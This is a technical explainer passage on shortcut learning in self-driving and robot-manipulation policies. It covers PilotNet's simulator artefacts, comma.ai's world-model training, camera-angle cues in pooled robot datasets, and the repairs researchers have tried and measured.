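The formula is right for the road surface, where lower rows show nearer ground, but wrong for anything upright. With a camera 1.5 m above the road and a shift of 0.5 m, the base of a pole that appears 60 pixels below the horizon moves 20 pixels sideways. A point halfway up to the horizon moves 10, and a point level with the horizon doesn't move. If the camera had really moved, the whole pole would have shifted by 20 pixels, because all of it is equally far away. In the altered image, the pole leans by one pixel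 sideways for every three rows. The lean equals $s/h$ at any distance, so a single tree, signpost or parked car is enough to reveal the shift.

NVIDIA had used this warp in both training and simulation since the first version of PilotNet. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) noted the distortions but wrote that they "don't pose a big problem for network training". Their car steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical local drive, so they had little reason to think otherwise.

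But the shift also determined the correct path in training, because each altered image was paired with a path back to where the human had driven. A network could therefore produce that path from the lean of upright objects alone, without finding the lane. The same rule worked in the simulator. Upright objects leaned more as the simulated car strayed further from the recorded path, and steering to straighten them took the car back to that path, even through a lane change. On a real road, upright objects don't lean, wherever the car is, so a network that relies on the lean gets no signal to correct its course.

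The simulator therefore gave higher scores to networks that made better use of the artefacts. The engineers favoured these networks each time they kept a change because it raised the simulated distance. Bojarski and colleagues describe their tuning as "human-engineered gradient descent" on the simulator's score.

The team saw the same behaviour on synthetic images of a flat world, where the flat-road assumption is correct, so poles were not the only source. They concluded that networks can also pick up pixel-level effects too subtle for people to see. One plausible source of these effects is the blending of neighbouring pixels when a row shifts by a fraction of a pixel. More accurate geometry might therefore not remove the shortcut.

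### One road recorded twice

To measure how much a network relied on artefacts, the team drove the same route on the Garden State Parkway twice, keeping to the left edge of the lane the first time and the right edge of the same lane the second time. They then let the network steer in a simulation built from each recording. A network that follows the road should take the same position in the lane both times, while one that follows artefacts should drift towards the edge the driver kept to. This is a counterfactual test because the driver's position changes while the road stays the same, apart from differences between the drives, such as traffic.

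The team called the effect "model affinity to perturbation artifacts", or MAPA, and scored it as follows:

$$\text{MAPA}=\frac{1}{2}\left|\frac{y_L-\bar y}{y_{HL}}+\frac{y_R-\bar y}{y_{HR}}\right|\times 100\%$$

Here $y_L$ and $y_R$ are the network's average distances from the lane centre in the simulations built from the left-hand and right-hand recordings, and $\bar y$ is their average. The human driver's distances in the same recordings are $y_{HL}$ and $y_{HR}$. Distances are positive to the left of centre and negative to the right.

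In the team's example, the human drives 1 m to either side of the centre and the network drives 0.5 m to either side. The average $\bar y$ is zero, and the score is ½(0.5 + 0.5), or 50%, meaning that the network reproduced half of the difference between the human's two positions.

Now suppose the human drives 0.4 m to either side of centre, and the network drives 0.4 m left in one simulation and 0.2 m left in the other. Its average position is 0.3 m left. Subtracting this removes the network's constant pull to the left and leaves only the part that depends on the recording, which is +0.1 m in one simulation and −0.1 m in the other. The score is ½(0.1/0.4 + 0.1/0.4), or 25%. If the network had driven 0.3 m left both times, it would have scored 0% despite never being in the middle of the lane. A network with a low score therefore isn't following the driver through the artefacts, but it may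 still drive badly.

### Why marking the lane centre helped

Networks trained to return to the human's path, and tuned to drive far between failures in simulation, often scored above 50%. The team then had people mark the lane edges in the training video and used the line midway between those edges as the target. Networks trained on this target scored below 5%.

Suppose the human was driving 20 cm left of the lane centre, and the warp makes the car appear 30 cm further right than it was. The altered image then shows a car 10 cm right of centre. The old target was a correction of 30 cm, which is the same as the shift and can be read from the lean. The new target is a correction of 10 cm. If the human had been driving 20 cm right of centre, the lean would have been the same, but the new target would have been a correction of 50 cm.

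Human drivers in the recordings typically strayed about 20 cm from the centre. The errors below are based on that distance and assume a network that relied entirely on one cue and read it perfectly.

| Training target | Typical error using lane markings | Typical error using the lean |
|---|---|---|
| The human's path | 20 cm | none |
| The marked lane centre | none | 20 cm |

With the old target, the lean was a better guide than the lane markings, because nothing on the road could show how far the human had wandered. With the new target, the lane markings gave the more accurate answer, and training could exploit that. The lean was still informative. In 2016 Bojarski and colleagues drew their artificial shifts from a distribution twice as wide as the human variation, and at that ratio the correlation between the lean and the new correction would still be about 0.89.

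To weaken the link further, the team records from several cameras, typically three, mounted at different points across the car, and picks one at random for each training example. Each camera's image needs a different warp to produce the same view, so the same position in the lane appears with different distortions.

Bojarski and colleagues report excellent driving on the road after the change, but don't compare distances before and after it. By mid-2020, PilotNet averaged about 500 km between takeovers on highways. Other improvements contributed to that figure, including sharper images of the distant road, which raised the simulated distance by about half. The simulator still used the flat-road warp, so the team needed the MAPA test to check that the simulator's scores were meaningful.

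### The same shortcut with better geometry

Labelling lane edges takes a lot of human work and builds in an assumption about where a car should drive. Comma.ai, which makes the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot, wanted its models to learn from human driving without such labels. *Autonomy*, a company post from 2024, says that in March 2021 comma.ai first shipped, as an option, a model that could steer well without instructions to stay between lane lines, and that it made this the default in July 2022.

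comma.ai also needed a simulator, for the same reason as NVIDIA. A person who is 10 cm off-centre on a straight road will probably just carry on straight, so a network that copies the most likely human path won't correct a drift of 10 cm either. By the time of Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, the company had a simulator that estimated the distance to each point in a frame, placed the points in three dimensions and redrew them from the new position. This is called depth-based reprojection. If the distances are right, a pole shifts as a whole and stays upright.

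The distances are not always right, though. A companion post with the same title, *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, lists the remaining faults. Reflections and lights look wrong at night, and the simulator has to fill in whatever the original camera couldn't see. To limit these faults, the engineers usually kept the simulated car within 4 m of the recorded position. But some artefacts still varied with the distance between the recorded and simulated positions, and the policy used them to predict the driver's path, which comma.ai, like NVIDIA, called "cheating".

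### Limiting what the network can see

Goff and colleagues' countermeasure is an information bottleneck, which lets the visual part of the network pass only about 700 bits of features to the steering part. For comparison, PilotNet's later input, a colour image of 209 by 113 pixels, takes up about 567,000 bits at eight bits per value. The bottleneck is meant to keep what matters for driving and drop the traces of image processing.

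Limiting the visual layers' output to 700 bits can't guarantee that it leaves out the car's displacement, because recording that to the nearest 5 cm, anywhere within 4 m on either side, takes only about eight bits. Whether the layers record it depends on whether doing so helps during training. When comma.ai first tried limiting the information in 2021, with a simulator that used a flat-road warp like NVIDIA's, it trained the visual layers on unaltered footage and penalised them for the amount of information in their output. Such footage has no warping artefacts, so detecting them would have added to the penalty without improving the predictions. The engineers then froze those layers and trained only the steering part in the simulator.

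Goff and colleagues also built a simulator that generates images with a world model instead of redrawing recorded frames. A world model is a network that predicts the next image from past images and the car's movements. The engineers can command a movement, such as half a metre to the left, and the model generates the view from there. It also outputs the path the car should take, which serves as the training target. A model that has learned only from past frames has the same trouble recovering as a cloned policy, so the engineers also give it frames from a later point in the recording. Its images and target path then lead back to where the human driver ended up.

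*Autonomy* had predicted that the artefacts of a generative simulator would be less predictable, in which case they should reveal less about the car's displacement. But using later frames could leak information in a new way, because the generated images then depend on what the driver did next. In one of the companion post's examples, a traffic light turns green to fit the recorded future. A version of NVIDIA's two-recordings test could check whether a policy uses such clues.

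### What comma.ai's tests showed

Goff and colleagues used two sets of pass-or-fail tests to compare policies trained in each simulator with an "off-policy" one trained only on recordings.

| Training | First set passed | Second set passed |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 |
| Depth-based reprojection | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 |
| World model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 |

The policies ranked in the opposite order on prediction error for recorded driving, and the policy that failed most of the tests had the lowest error. The gap between the two simulators is only one test, which is too small to show that either is better.

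The table gives strong evidence that practice in a simulator helps, but much weaker evidence about the 700-bit bottleneck, because Goff and colleagues report no test without it. A policy trained in the reprojection simulator without the bottleneck might have failed on real roads as PilotNet did, or it might have been fine.

They also ran a field trial with 500 users. Images from a real camera contain no simulator artefacts, so a policy that depended on those artefacts would have lost its cue in the trial. comma.ai then put the work into general use. Its *openpilot 0.10* introduced training supervised by the world model, and in March 2026 it released *openpilot 0.11*, which it describes as the first robotics agent trained entirely in a learned simulation. Continued use on the road is encouraging, but it doesn't separate the effect of the bottleneck from the effects of the new simulator and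 other changes.

### Other inputs that reveal the way back

Recovery training can create this kind of shortcut without image artefacts if another input shows where the correct path lies. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) reports an example in networks that drive in the CARLA simulator. These networks receive "target points" from a map, on average about 30 m apart, which mark the route and always lie in the centre of a lane. When the researchers forced a car out of its lane, it steered towards the nearest target point. This brought it back to the centre of its lane if the point was close, but if the point lay beyond a bend, the car could cut the corner into oncoming traffic.

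The shortcut improved driving enough to hide the underlying weakness. One network completed an average of 84% of its routes with target points, but 56% when it received only commands such as "turn right". Jaeger and colleagues reduced the dependence by changing a layer that had lost the positions of objects in the image through averaging. Collisions with fixed objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding images that showed the view from the car as if it had shifted and rotated in its lane cut them to 0.10. These images came from a second camera in the simulator, so the researchers didn't have to warp existing ones.

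Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) encountered a related problem with openpilot itself in *LaWanle*. They trained its September 2026 lane-keeping model to turn at junctions in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs scenes from recorded drives. In a further round of training, they pushed the car off its line at junctions and gave the model the path back. The resulting policy recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a policy trained for just as long without these examples. But it was no better at turns it drove by itself, and it did worse in one of the other simulators.

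The new policy had come to depend on its route input, a series of points marking the way ahead. When the researchers moved these points 1.75 m sideways, the planned path moved by about 0.67 m, twice as far as the comparison policy's. In another simulator, Odyssey, the supplied route can be metres away from the lane at corners. Of 12 turns that the original policy drove cleanly in Odyssey, the new policy managed 2 with the supplied route and 11 with an accurate one.

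They tried a remedy similar in principle to NVIDIA's. To break the correlation, they shifted the route at random in two out of three recovery training episodes, while the target still led to the true lane. The policy's dependence on the route fell back to about the level of the comparison policy, and it completed 6 of the 12 turns. However, it did not drive turns measurably better overall than a policy trained for as long on the old data.

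### Simulators in 2026

The simulators AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM all reconstruct real scenes and draw them from wherever the policy takes the car. They might contain artefacts that grow with distance from the recorded path, as NVIDIA's did. Leading driving models failed so many turns in these simulators that *LaWanle* includes a check on rendering artefacts. It compares one model's plans from real frames with its plans from simulated frames at the same recorded positions. The plans were wrong about equally often, with 4 errors in 182 on one kind of frame and 5 in 182 on the other.

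This makes it unlikely that poor image quality caused the failures they studied. It is little help in judging the PilotNet shortcut, because a car at its recorded position has no displacement for the artefacts to reveal. The transfer of training between simulators is more informative. After training mainly in AlpaSim, openpilot's success rate on turns rose from 19% to 76% there, from 11% to 56% in Odyssey and from 3% to 47% in HUGSIM. A shortcut that relied on artefacts specific to AlpaSim should not have transferred so well. But all three simulators rebuild scenes from recordings and may share some faults, and none of these results comes from a real road.

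In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report on the same line of work and again find that performance on recordings is a poor guide to how well a network drives. In one group of training experiments, extra training on recorded driving gave the lowest prediction error but added the most at-fault crashes and road departures. The shipped openpilot model scored 0.377 out of 1 in AlpaSim, compared with 0.907 after further training. The shipped model has no route input and isn't designed to turn at junctions, so its low score is not evidence that openpilot still relies on artefacts.

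The most direct way to check a simulator is to compare its results with road tests. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) does this for six versions of a driving policy, using a learned simulator. The simulator ranked the versions in the same order as road tests did for two faults, dangerous lane changes and late braking, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.84 in absolute value. With only six versions, a correlation of 0.88 is compatible, by the usual approximation, with a true value anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.99.

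PilotNet's simulator results also matched road results at first, but stopped matching after its engineers had spent long enough improving the simulator score. A simulator that matches road results for current policies may stop doing so once engineers use it to choose new ones, so they need to keep repeating the comparison. This is especially important for Xiaomi's engineers, because they also train the policy in a simulator built on their world model.

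## Robot policies that act on the camera angle instead of the instruction

PilotNet learned from distortions that its engineers had introduced. Misleading cues can also arise by accident in collections of robot demonstrations, because each laboratory films its own tasks in its own rooms. Xing and colleagues found that policies trained on the largest open-source collection of this kind acted on such cues, then reproduced the effect with one robot arm and two cameras.

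Open X-Embodiment is a collection of datasets with more than a million recorded episodes in total. One of them, Bridge, includes the task "put the spoon on the towel". Only the RT-1 dataset includes the task "pick up the coke". Xing and colleagues gave the spoon instruction to three policies trained on the collection, using SIMPLER, a simulator that imitates the settings of both datasets. All three policies consistently reached for the Coke can.

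They attribute this to the policies relying on how the scene looked. But the two settings differ in many ways, including the robot, the background and the camera, so the test can't show which of these the policies were using.

The second experiment isolates camera position as a cue, and the arm often did the task that went with that position. Xing and colleagues further trained (fine-tuned) π0, which its developers had already trained on large robot datasets, on two small sets of 20 demonstrations. Only the left camera filmed the first set, in which the instruction was to put a tissue bag on a plate. Only the right camera filmed the second, in which the instruction was to put a snack bag on the plate. Both bags were on the table throughout, so the objects in view did not indicate the task.

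### Why pooled datasets tie tasks to scenes

Moving a robot, its table and its cameras takes time, so a laboratory usually records many episodes of a few tasks in a few scenes. Most datasets in Open X-Embodiment have fewer than ten distinct tasks, and of the collection's 182,158 tasks, only 165 appear in more than one dataset. A policy that recognises the laboratory in the camera image can therefore narrow down the possible tasks a great deal without using the instruction.

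To measure how varied the images are, Xing and colleagues took the first image of each episode and used two pretrained networks to turn it into a list of features. They then computed

$$S=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-t\lVert x-y\rVert^2}\right]}$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the features of two images drawn at random from a dataset, and $t$ sets how close two images must be to count as similar. If all the images are identical, $S$ is 1, and it grows as they spread out. The robot datasets scored far below ordinary image collections. Even DROID, whose makers set out to record varied scenes, was several orders of magnitude less varied. The robot datasets also formed separate clusters with little overlap, whereas the ordinary image collections mixed together. Xing and colleagues call this separation fragmentation.

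A single dataset can also be fragmented. In one from Berkeley, people's activity changed the background over time as the tasks changed, so particular tasks went with particular backgrounds. In the Language Table dataset, the lighting changed occasionally, but the tasks did not change with it. Its images also form clusters, but these are harmless because they are unrelated to the task.

In training, the image and the instruction both identify the task, so a policy could rely on either. Xing and colleagues suggest that policies rely on the image because it differs more between datasets, which makes it easier to learn from. Instructions from different laboratories are often similar ("pick up", "open", "close"), while the rooms look quite different. They support this with a linear model whose weights start at zero. The first training update to each weight is proportional to the covariance between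 that input and the correct action, which grows with the input's numerical range. If the camera input differs by 10 units between two datasets and the instruction input by 1, the weight on the camera initially grows ten times as fast. A VLA is far from linear, so the linear model makes their suggestion plausible but doesn't prove it.

### How much the camera angle reveals

The strength of the correlation can be worked out exactly for two datasets with nothing in common. Entropy, written $H$, measures uncertainty in bits: four equally likely instructions have an entropy of 2 bits, and a single possible instruction has an entropy of 0. Mutual information, $I(u,v)$, is the number of bits that knowing $v$ reveals about $u$. Here $u$ is the instruction and $v$ is the camera angle. Xing and colleagues use a normalised version,

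$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}$$

which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other.

Suppose the two datasets contribute equally many episodes and share no instructions or angles, and that within each dataset the angle is independent of the instruction. Identifying an instruction in the pooled data takes one bit for which dataset it comes from, plus the average uncertainty within the datasets:

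$$H(u)=1+\frac{H(u_1)+H(u_2)}{2}$$

The same holds for $H(v)$. The angle reveals which dataset an episode comes from, which is worth one bit, and nothing more, so $I(u,v)=1$. Writing $C$ for the sum of the four entropies within the datasets gives

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2}{2+C/2}=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

If each dataset has one instruction and one angle, as with the two bags, $C$ is 0 and the result is 1.0. If each has four equally likely instructions and four equally likely angles, every entropy is 2 bits, so $C$ is 8 and the result is 4/12, or 0.33.

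In the second case, the angle still identifies the dataset with certainty, and the mutual information is still one bit. That bit is enough to determine the task when each dataset has one instruction, but when each has four, it only narrows eight possible tasks to four, and the policy needs other information to choose among them. Variety within the datasets therefore doesn't remove the cue, but it makes the cue insufficient on its own.

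Weakening the cue itself requires the datasets to overlap. Xing and colleagues propose "bridge" data, in which both cameras film a third task. Suppose the four combinations below contain equal numbers of demonstrations.

| Instruction | Left camera | Right camera |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue bag | 25% | none |
| Snack bag | none | 25% |
| Third object | 25% | 25% |

The instruction now has an entropy of 1.5 bits, and the angle has an entropy of 1 bit. Half the demonstrations involve the third object, for which both cameras are equally likely, so the mutual information falls to 0.5 bits. The normalised mutual information is 2 × 0.5/2.5, or 0.4, compared with 1.0 without the third row.

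Xing and colleagues also give an upper limit on the correlation between overlapping datasets, but it doesn't always hold. They count an instruction as shared if it appears in both datasets, however rare it is in one of them. Suppose both datasets contain the same two instructions and the same two angles. In the first, 90% of episodes have the first instruction and, independently, 90% have the first angle. In the second, both proportions are 10%, again independently. Their formula gives a limit of 0, but the normalised mutual information between instruction and angle in the combined data is 0.32. The proof works only when shared items are equally common in both datasets. A laboratory that adds a handful of episodes from another camera may therefore get a low limit from the formula and still have a strong correlation in its data.

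### When more camera angles make things worse

To test these predictions, Xing and colleagues used ten simulated tasks from LIBERO, the benchmark that LIBERO-Plus extends. In every task, a robot has to put a bowl on a plate. The tasks differ only in where the bowl starts and how the instruction is worded. The researchers removed a second bowl from the scene, so a policy could ignore the instruction and still succeed by finding the remaining bowl. For training, they filmed two groups of tasks from different ranges of camera angles, then tested each group from the other's angles. A policy that relied on the angle would reach for where the bowl had been in the training images from that angle.

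Xing and colleagues trained Diffusion Policy, which receives images but no instruction, and two VLAs, the small MiniVLA and π0. All three relied less on the camera angle when each group's range of angles was wider or the two ranges were closer together. With enough variation, they sometimes succeeded at the swapped angles instead of always failing. They stopped following the angle before they learned to do the right task, so at one stage they did neither the right task nor the wrong one. Adding bowl positions to each group helped the two VLAs but not Diffusion Policy, which Xing and colleagues attribute to its lack of language input. π0 relied on the angle despite its earlier training on large robot datasets.

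The experimenters chose the angles for each model by looking for the range in which its behaviour changed. The results therefore show the direction in which variety and overlap change a policy's behaviour, but not how often an ordinary difference in camera position would mislead a policy. They also can't be used to rank the three models.

When Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera angles from two to ten by giving each task its own, MiniVLA's success at swapped angles fell to zero, because each angle now identified a single task. With five tasks at each of two angles, the angle provides 1 bit of information about the task, and the normalised mutual information between angle and task is 2/(3.32 + 1), or 0.46. With one angle per task, it is 1.0. A laboratory that moves its camera each time it starts a new task would create the same problem, even though its dataset would look more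 varied.

### Two repairs to the data on a real arm

Xing and colleagues then tried two repairs on a real arm, in a setup like the one with the two bags. People watched a video of each trial and scored it 1 if the arm clearly performed the task that went with the camera, 0 if it attempted the instructed task (successfully or not), and 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, such as when it reached between the two objects. The average score is the "shortcut degree". The table gives results for swapped cameras.

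| Training data for π0 | Shortcut degree | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one camera each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The same, plus a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| The same two tasks, plus synthetic views from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The bridge data contain no example of either original task from the other camera. π0 learned from the third object that the camera doesn't determine the task, and applied this to the other two objects.

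For the second repair, an image-generating network called ZeroNVS produced a version of every image from the other camera's position. This fills in the missing combinations without new recordings, but it may leave a subtler shortcut. In the augmented data, all real images from the right camera come from one task, and all synthetic images from that position come from the other. A network that can detect traces of image processing, as PilotNet could, might still identify the task without the instruction. At test time every image is real, so such a network would again perform the task recorded from that camera in training. This could explain why the shortcut degree stayed above zero, though Xing and colleagues did not test this.

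Each condition had ten trials, so each success rate is probably based on 20 trials. That is enough to show that both repairs helped, but a difference between 15 and 11 successes could easily be due to chance. The table also has no row for a third object filmed by only one camera. That comparison would show how much of the gain came just from having more demonstrations.

A third repair is to swap objects between scenes. Xing and colleagues trained π0 to move a banana on a yellow tablecloth, filmed from the left, and a watermelon on a bare table, filmed from the right. When each object appeared with only one background and camera angle, the shortcut degree was 0.8. They then cut the objects out of the images, filled in the gaps and pasted each object into the other's scenes. This reduced the policy's reliance on the shortcut.

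All these experiments involved only a few tasks, with cues that the experimenters had planted. Xing and colleagues did not identify which cues policies pick up from the full Open X-Embodiment collection or show that augmentation works at that scale. They note that the developers of two leading policies, π0.5 and Gemini Robotics, largely avoided the collection and recorded their own, more controlled data. This fits their account, but those developers also changed many other things.

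### Making the visual cue harder to use

Repairing the data requires knowing which correlation to break, and new recordings are expensive, so other researchers have tried to change the model. In October 2026, Gerigk and colleagues repeated the two-camera test in simulation on a wider range of models. They replaced the human scorers with a rule that counted a trial as a shortcut if the gripper was nearer to the wrong bowl location when it first closed.

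The researchers also looked for where the camera angle enters the computation. In these models, the part that produces actions draws on the image and the instruction at many successive layers. The researchers blocked either the image or the instruction at a single layer and measured how the internal representation of the action changed. In the early layers, the image shifted this representation towards the task associated with the camera angle. In SmolVLA, a small model that resisted the shortcut, later layers used the instruction to shift it back. In models prone to the shortcut, this correction was weak or in the wrong direction.

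Their repair, task scrubbing, resembles Wen's remedy for the copycat problem. A classifier learns to predict the task from the visual features alone, while the visual layers learn to make that prediction harder. The visual features therefore keep shifting, so the instruction becomes a more consistent guide to the task. The features still contain information about the task, and a new classifier trained afterwards could still predict the task from them. The percentages below are for the largest difference in camera angle, without and with scrubbing.

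| Model | Shortcut rate, swapped angles | Success, swapped angles | Success, familiar angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 99 → 0 | 0 → 48 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5 | 100 → 28 | 0 → 28 | 66 → 45 |
| SmolVLA | 0 → 0 | 10 → 73 | 62 → 74 |

SmolVLA's first figures show that a policy can avoid the shortcut and still fail nine times in ten. π0.5's averages combine three training runs with different results. Scrubbing worked in two of them, but in the third the policy still took the shortcut about 90% of the time.

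Scrubbing also worked on other cues. On a real robot, Gerigk and colleagues paired the side where the robot should place a cup with the cup's colour and with a blue towel in the background. One version of SmolVLA followed these cues in every trial where the pairings were swapped. After scrubbing, it followed the instruction in all of them, though this result comes from a single training run.

A practical weakness of the method is that someone must choose how strongly to scrub. Gerigk and colleagues chose the strength partly by checking success on swapped pairs, but an engineer who doesn't know what the misleading cue is has no such pairs. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a reliable way to set the strength from ordinary data.

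### Comparing the scene with and without the object

Some of the researchers who worked with Xing developed a repair that needs no training at all. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, run the policy twice at each step. The first run uses the camera image $o$, and the second uses a copy, $\hat o$, from which software has erased the objects relevant to the task. Whatever the policy would do without seeing those objects must come from the rest of the scene. The method reduces the probability of such actions:

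$$\pi^*(a)\;\propto\;\pi(a\mid o)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid o)}{\pi(a\mid \hat o)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction, and $\alpha=0$ leaves the policy unchanged. For example, suppose the requested cup is on the left, but in training this background usually appeared when the robot reached right. With the cup visible, the policy gives "left" a probability of 0.4 and "right" 0.6. With the cup erased, it gives them 0.1 and 0.9. If $\alpha=1$, "left" scores 0.4 × (0.4/0.1) = 1.6 and "right" scores 0.6 × (0.6/0.9) = 0.4, which normalize to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. With $\alpha=0.2$, the value that worked best for π0, "left" rises only to 0.49.

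π0 outputs movements without probabilities, so the researchers draw 24 candidate movements and estimate the probabilities from how these are distributed.

In SIMPLER, the method raised average success over nine tasks from 16.8% to 25.3% for a policy called OpenVLA, and from 63.9% to 69.6% for π0. The gains of 50.6% and 8.9% that Wu and colleagues report are relative increases. On six real tasks, π0's success rate roughly doubled (a relative gain of 108%), although on the hardest task, stacking cubes, it succeeded twice in 20 attempts instead of once. Running the policy a second time lengthened each of π0's steps from 0.66 to 1.09 seconds, and real tasks took 24% longer overall.

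Wu and colleagues instructed OpenVLA to move a blue bottle near a sponge and mapped which parts of the image most affected its output. The map highlighted a Coke can, an object that had appeared often in training. A Coke can also distracted Xing's three policies, and the two findings may be linked.

The formula can only amplify a policy's existing response to the requested object. If a policy acts on the camera angle alone, erasing the object makes no difference, so the ratio is 1 for every action and the correction does nothing. The correction should therefore help least when a policy relies most on the camera angle.

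### Clutter and the limits of erasing it

The opposite approach is to erase everything except the relevant objects. *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (2026) uses the instruction to identify those objects, then paints over the distractors before the image reaches the policy. This is meant to prevent errors such as picking up a spatula instead of a spoon.

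Distractors can be especially harmful when a robot sees through a camera on its wrist. In real-robot tests for *EyeRobot 2.0* (2026), a wrist-camera policy often reached for the largest or most distinctive object on the table. Once it had started reaching, the target was out of view and it couldn't recover. A policy with a separate, movable camera grasped the right object first significantly more often.

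Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, use masks of the relevant image regions during training only. They add a penalty during fine-tuning when the policy's attention strays from these regions. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes to the network's computation. They then tested π0.5 on stacking three blocks in simulation, with three to five irrelevant objects placed at random on the table. It succeeded 61% of the time with ordinary fine-tuning and 88% with the penalty.

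The overlap between the policy's attention and the relevant regions rose from 0.17 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this is weaker evidence than the success rates because training optimised the overlap directly. Low overlap alone also can't explain why clutter hurts performance. With ordinary fine-tuning, the overlap was about as low in familiar scenes, where π0.5 stacked the blocks 94% of the time. Another reason for caution is that when Gerigk and colleagues penalised attention to the image until the instruction accounted for over 90% of the measured influence on the action, π0 still took the camera shortcut in 68% of swapped trials.

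Erasing or masking objects also does little against the cue in Xing's experiments, the camera angle. The angle affects how everything in the scene looks, including the target, so no mask can remove it.

### Training a policy to ignore how the scene looks

Kim and colleagues built a repair in 2026 that does address the camera angle. They make copies of recorded clips, altered to imitate other camera positions, backgrounds, lighting and image noise. They train one network to give similar descriptions of the same clip however it looks, and different descriptions of different clips. A second network learns to group clips by their look instead. The training also penalises any information that the two networks' descriptions share.

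The policy then learns to use the current image and instruction to predict the first network's description of the next few moments. It chooses its action based on this prediction and a description of the current scene. Training keeps the scene description as unrelated as possible to the second network's output. Neither extra network is needed once the robot is in use.

Kim and colleagues repeated Xing's simulated test with two groups of five tasks, each filmed from its own range of angles. The table shows their results with parts of the method added or removed.

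| Policy | Shortcut degree | Success, swapped angles | Success, familiar angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 73% | 0% | 68% |
| With altered images from other datasets | 69% | 2% | 82% |
| With altered images and prediction of ordinary video features | 65% | 0% | 76% |
| Look-independent descriptions, no prediction | 3% | 62% | 50% |
| Full method | 5% | 58% | 66% |

The second row is consistent with Xing's success with synthetic views, because the two groups altered different data. Xing and colleagues generated the missing views of the tasks they would test. Kim and colleagues altered images from other datasets. The LIBERO demonstrations still tied each task to one range of angles, and the policy learned that correlation despite its training on varied images.

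The fourth row shows that descriptions ignoring the scene's look remove the shortcut even without prediction, and that prediction mainly recovers performance at familiar angles. A test on a real arm supports this. Kim and colleagues filmed tasks with red targets from the left and tasks with blue targets from the right, then swapped the angles. Success was 29.7% with plain cloning, 80.2% with the full method, and 83.3% with a version that described the present instead of predicting the future. Neither of the last two went for the wrong colour in these trials.

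The features used to choose actions also fit this pattern. In the plain policy, they were more similar for two different clips with the same look (0.70) than for the same clip with two different looks (0.52). The full method reversed this order, with similarities of 0.55 and 0.94.

The method depends on someone listing in advance the kinds of change that shouldn't matter, and camera angle was on the list. But it also helped with changes the researchers hadn't imitated in training. On real tasks with cast shadows, changing backgrounds and clutter in the foreground, it succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 64% for plain cloning.

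### What LIBERO-Plus scores measure

The 69.1% that Kim and colleagues achieved on LIBERO-Plus is an average over four kinds of visual change: camera, lighting, background and image noise. The strongest rival, OpenVLA-OFT, averaged 57.7% on these. The benchmark also changes the robot's starting pose, the layout of objects and the wording of the instruction. Kim and colleagues' policy scored 50.8% over all seven kinds of change, below OpenVLA-OFT's 55.8%. It succeeded only 2.9% of the time when the instructions were reworded, so a policy that follows an instruction from an unfamiliar angle may still fail when someone phrases the instruction differently.

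Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the *LIBERO-Plus* benchmark because policies were scoring close to 100% on the original LIBERO tasks. It has 10,030 test variants, of which 1,599 change the camera, according to a count in *DIVA* (2026). The policies train only on the original tasks. When the camera moved, the success rate of one policy, π0, fell from 94.2% to 15.8%.

This fall doesn't show that π0 had learned to identify the task from the camera angle. A new angle also changes how positions in the image correspond to movements of the arm, so a policy may attempt the right task but miss the object. Xing's swapped-camera test can distinguish these two causes because it records whether the robot performs the other task, whereas LIBERO-Plus records only success or failure.

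Fei and colleagues found that adding distracting objects barely affected several policies, including π0, but that moving the target caused a large drop in performance. They conclude that the policies had partly memorised where objects would be. The result for distractors differs from what Sun and colleagues found with π0.5, perhaps because Sun's objects had random materials and the tasks were different. These results suggest that a policy's resistance to clutter on one benchmark doesn't reliably predict its resistance on another.

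Scores also depend on whether the policy has a wrist camera, which the benchmark leaves in place when it moves the main one. After the main camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 59.7% of the time with a wrist camera, and a version without one succeeded 16.8% of the time. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) therefore hides the wrist view in both training and testing, because a policy could otherwise succeed by relying on the view that doesn't change. Kim and colleagues compared only policies without wrist cameras, so their figures aren't directly comparable with most published ones.

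By late 2026, overall scores were much higher, but camera changes remained difficult. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reported 69.7% on camera changes for a policy that expresses movements relative to a frame of reference inferred from the image instead of one fixed in the room. In October, *ΔWAM* (2026) reported the best overall score in its comparison, 87.8%, and 96.2% when the robot started in a different pose. Its score on camera changes was 60.9%, while the best competing policy scored about 76%.

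## Robots that carry out a familiar task when told to do another

A robot can also go wrong in a familiar scene when its user asks for something new. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) set out three identical white cups and trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one, plus one demonstration each for the left and right cups. When they asked for the left cup, the arm took the middle one in eight of ten trials, lifting it successfully each time. In another scene, they trained π0.5 to put an apple on a tray and then a banana. When told to put only the apple there, it moved both in eight of ten trials.

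### A known scene and a new instruction

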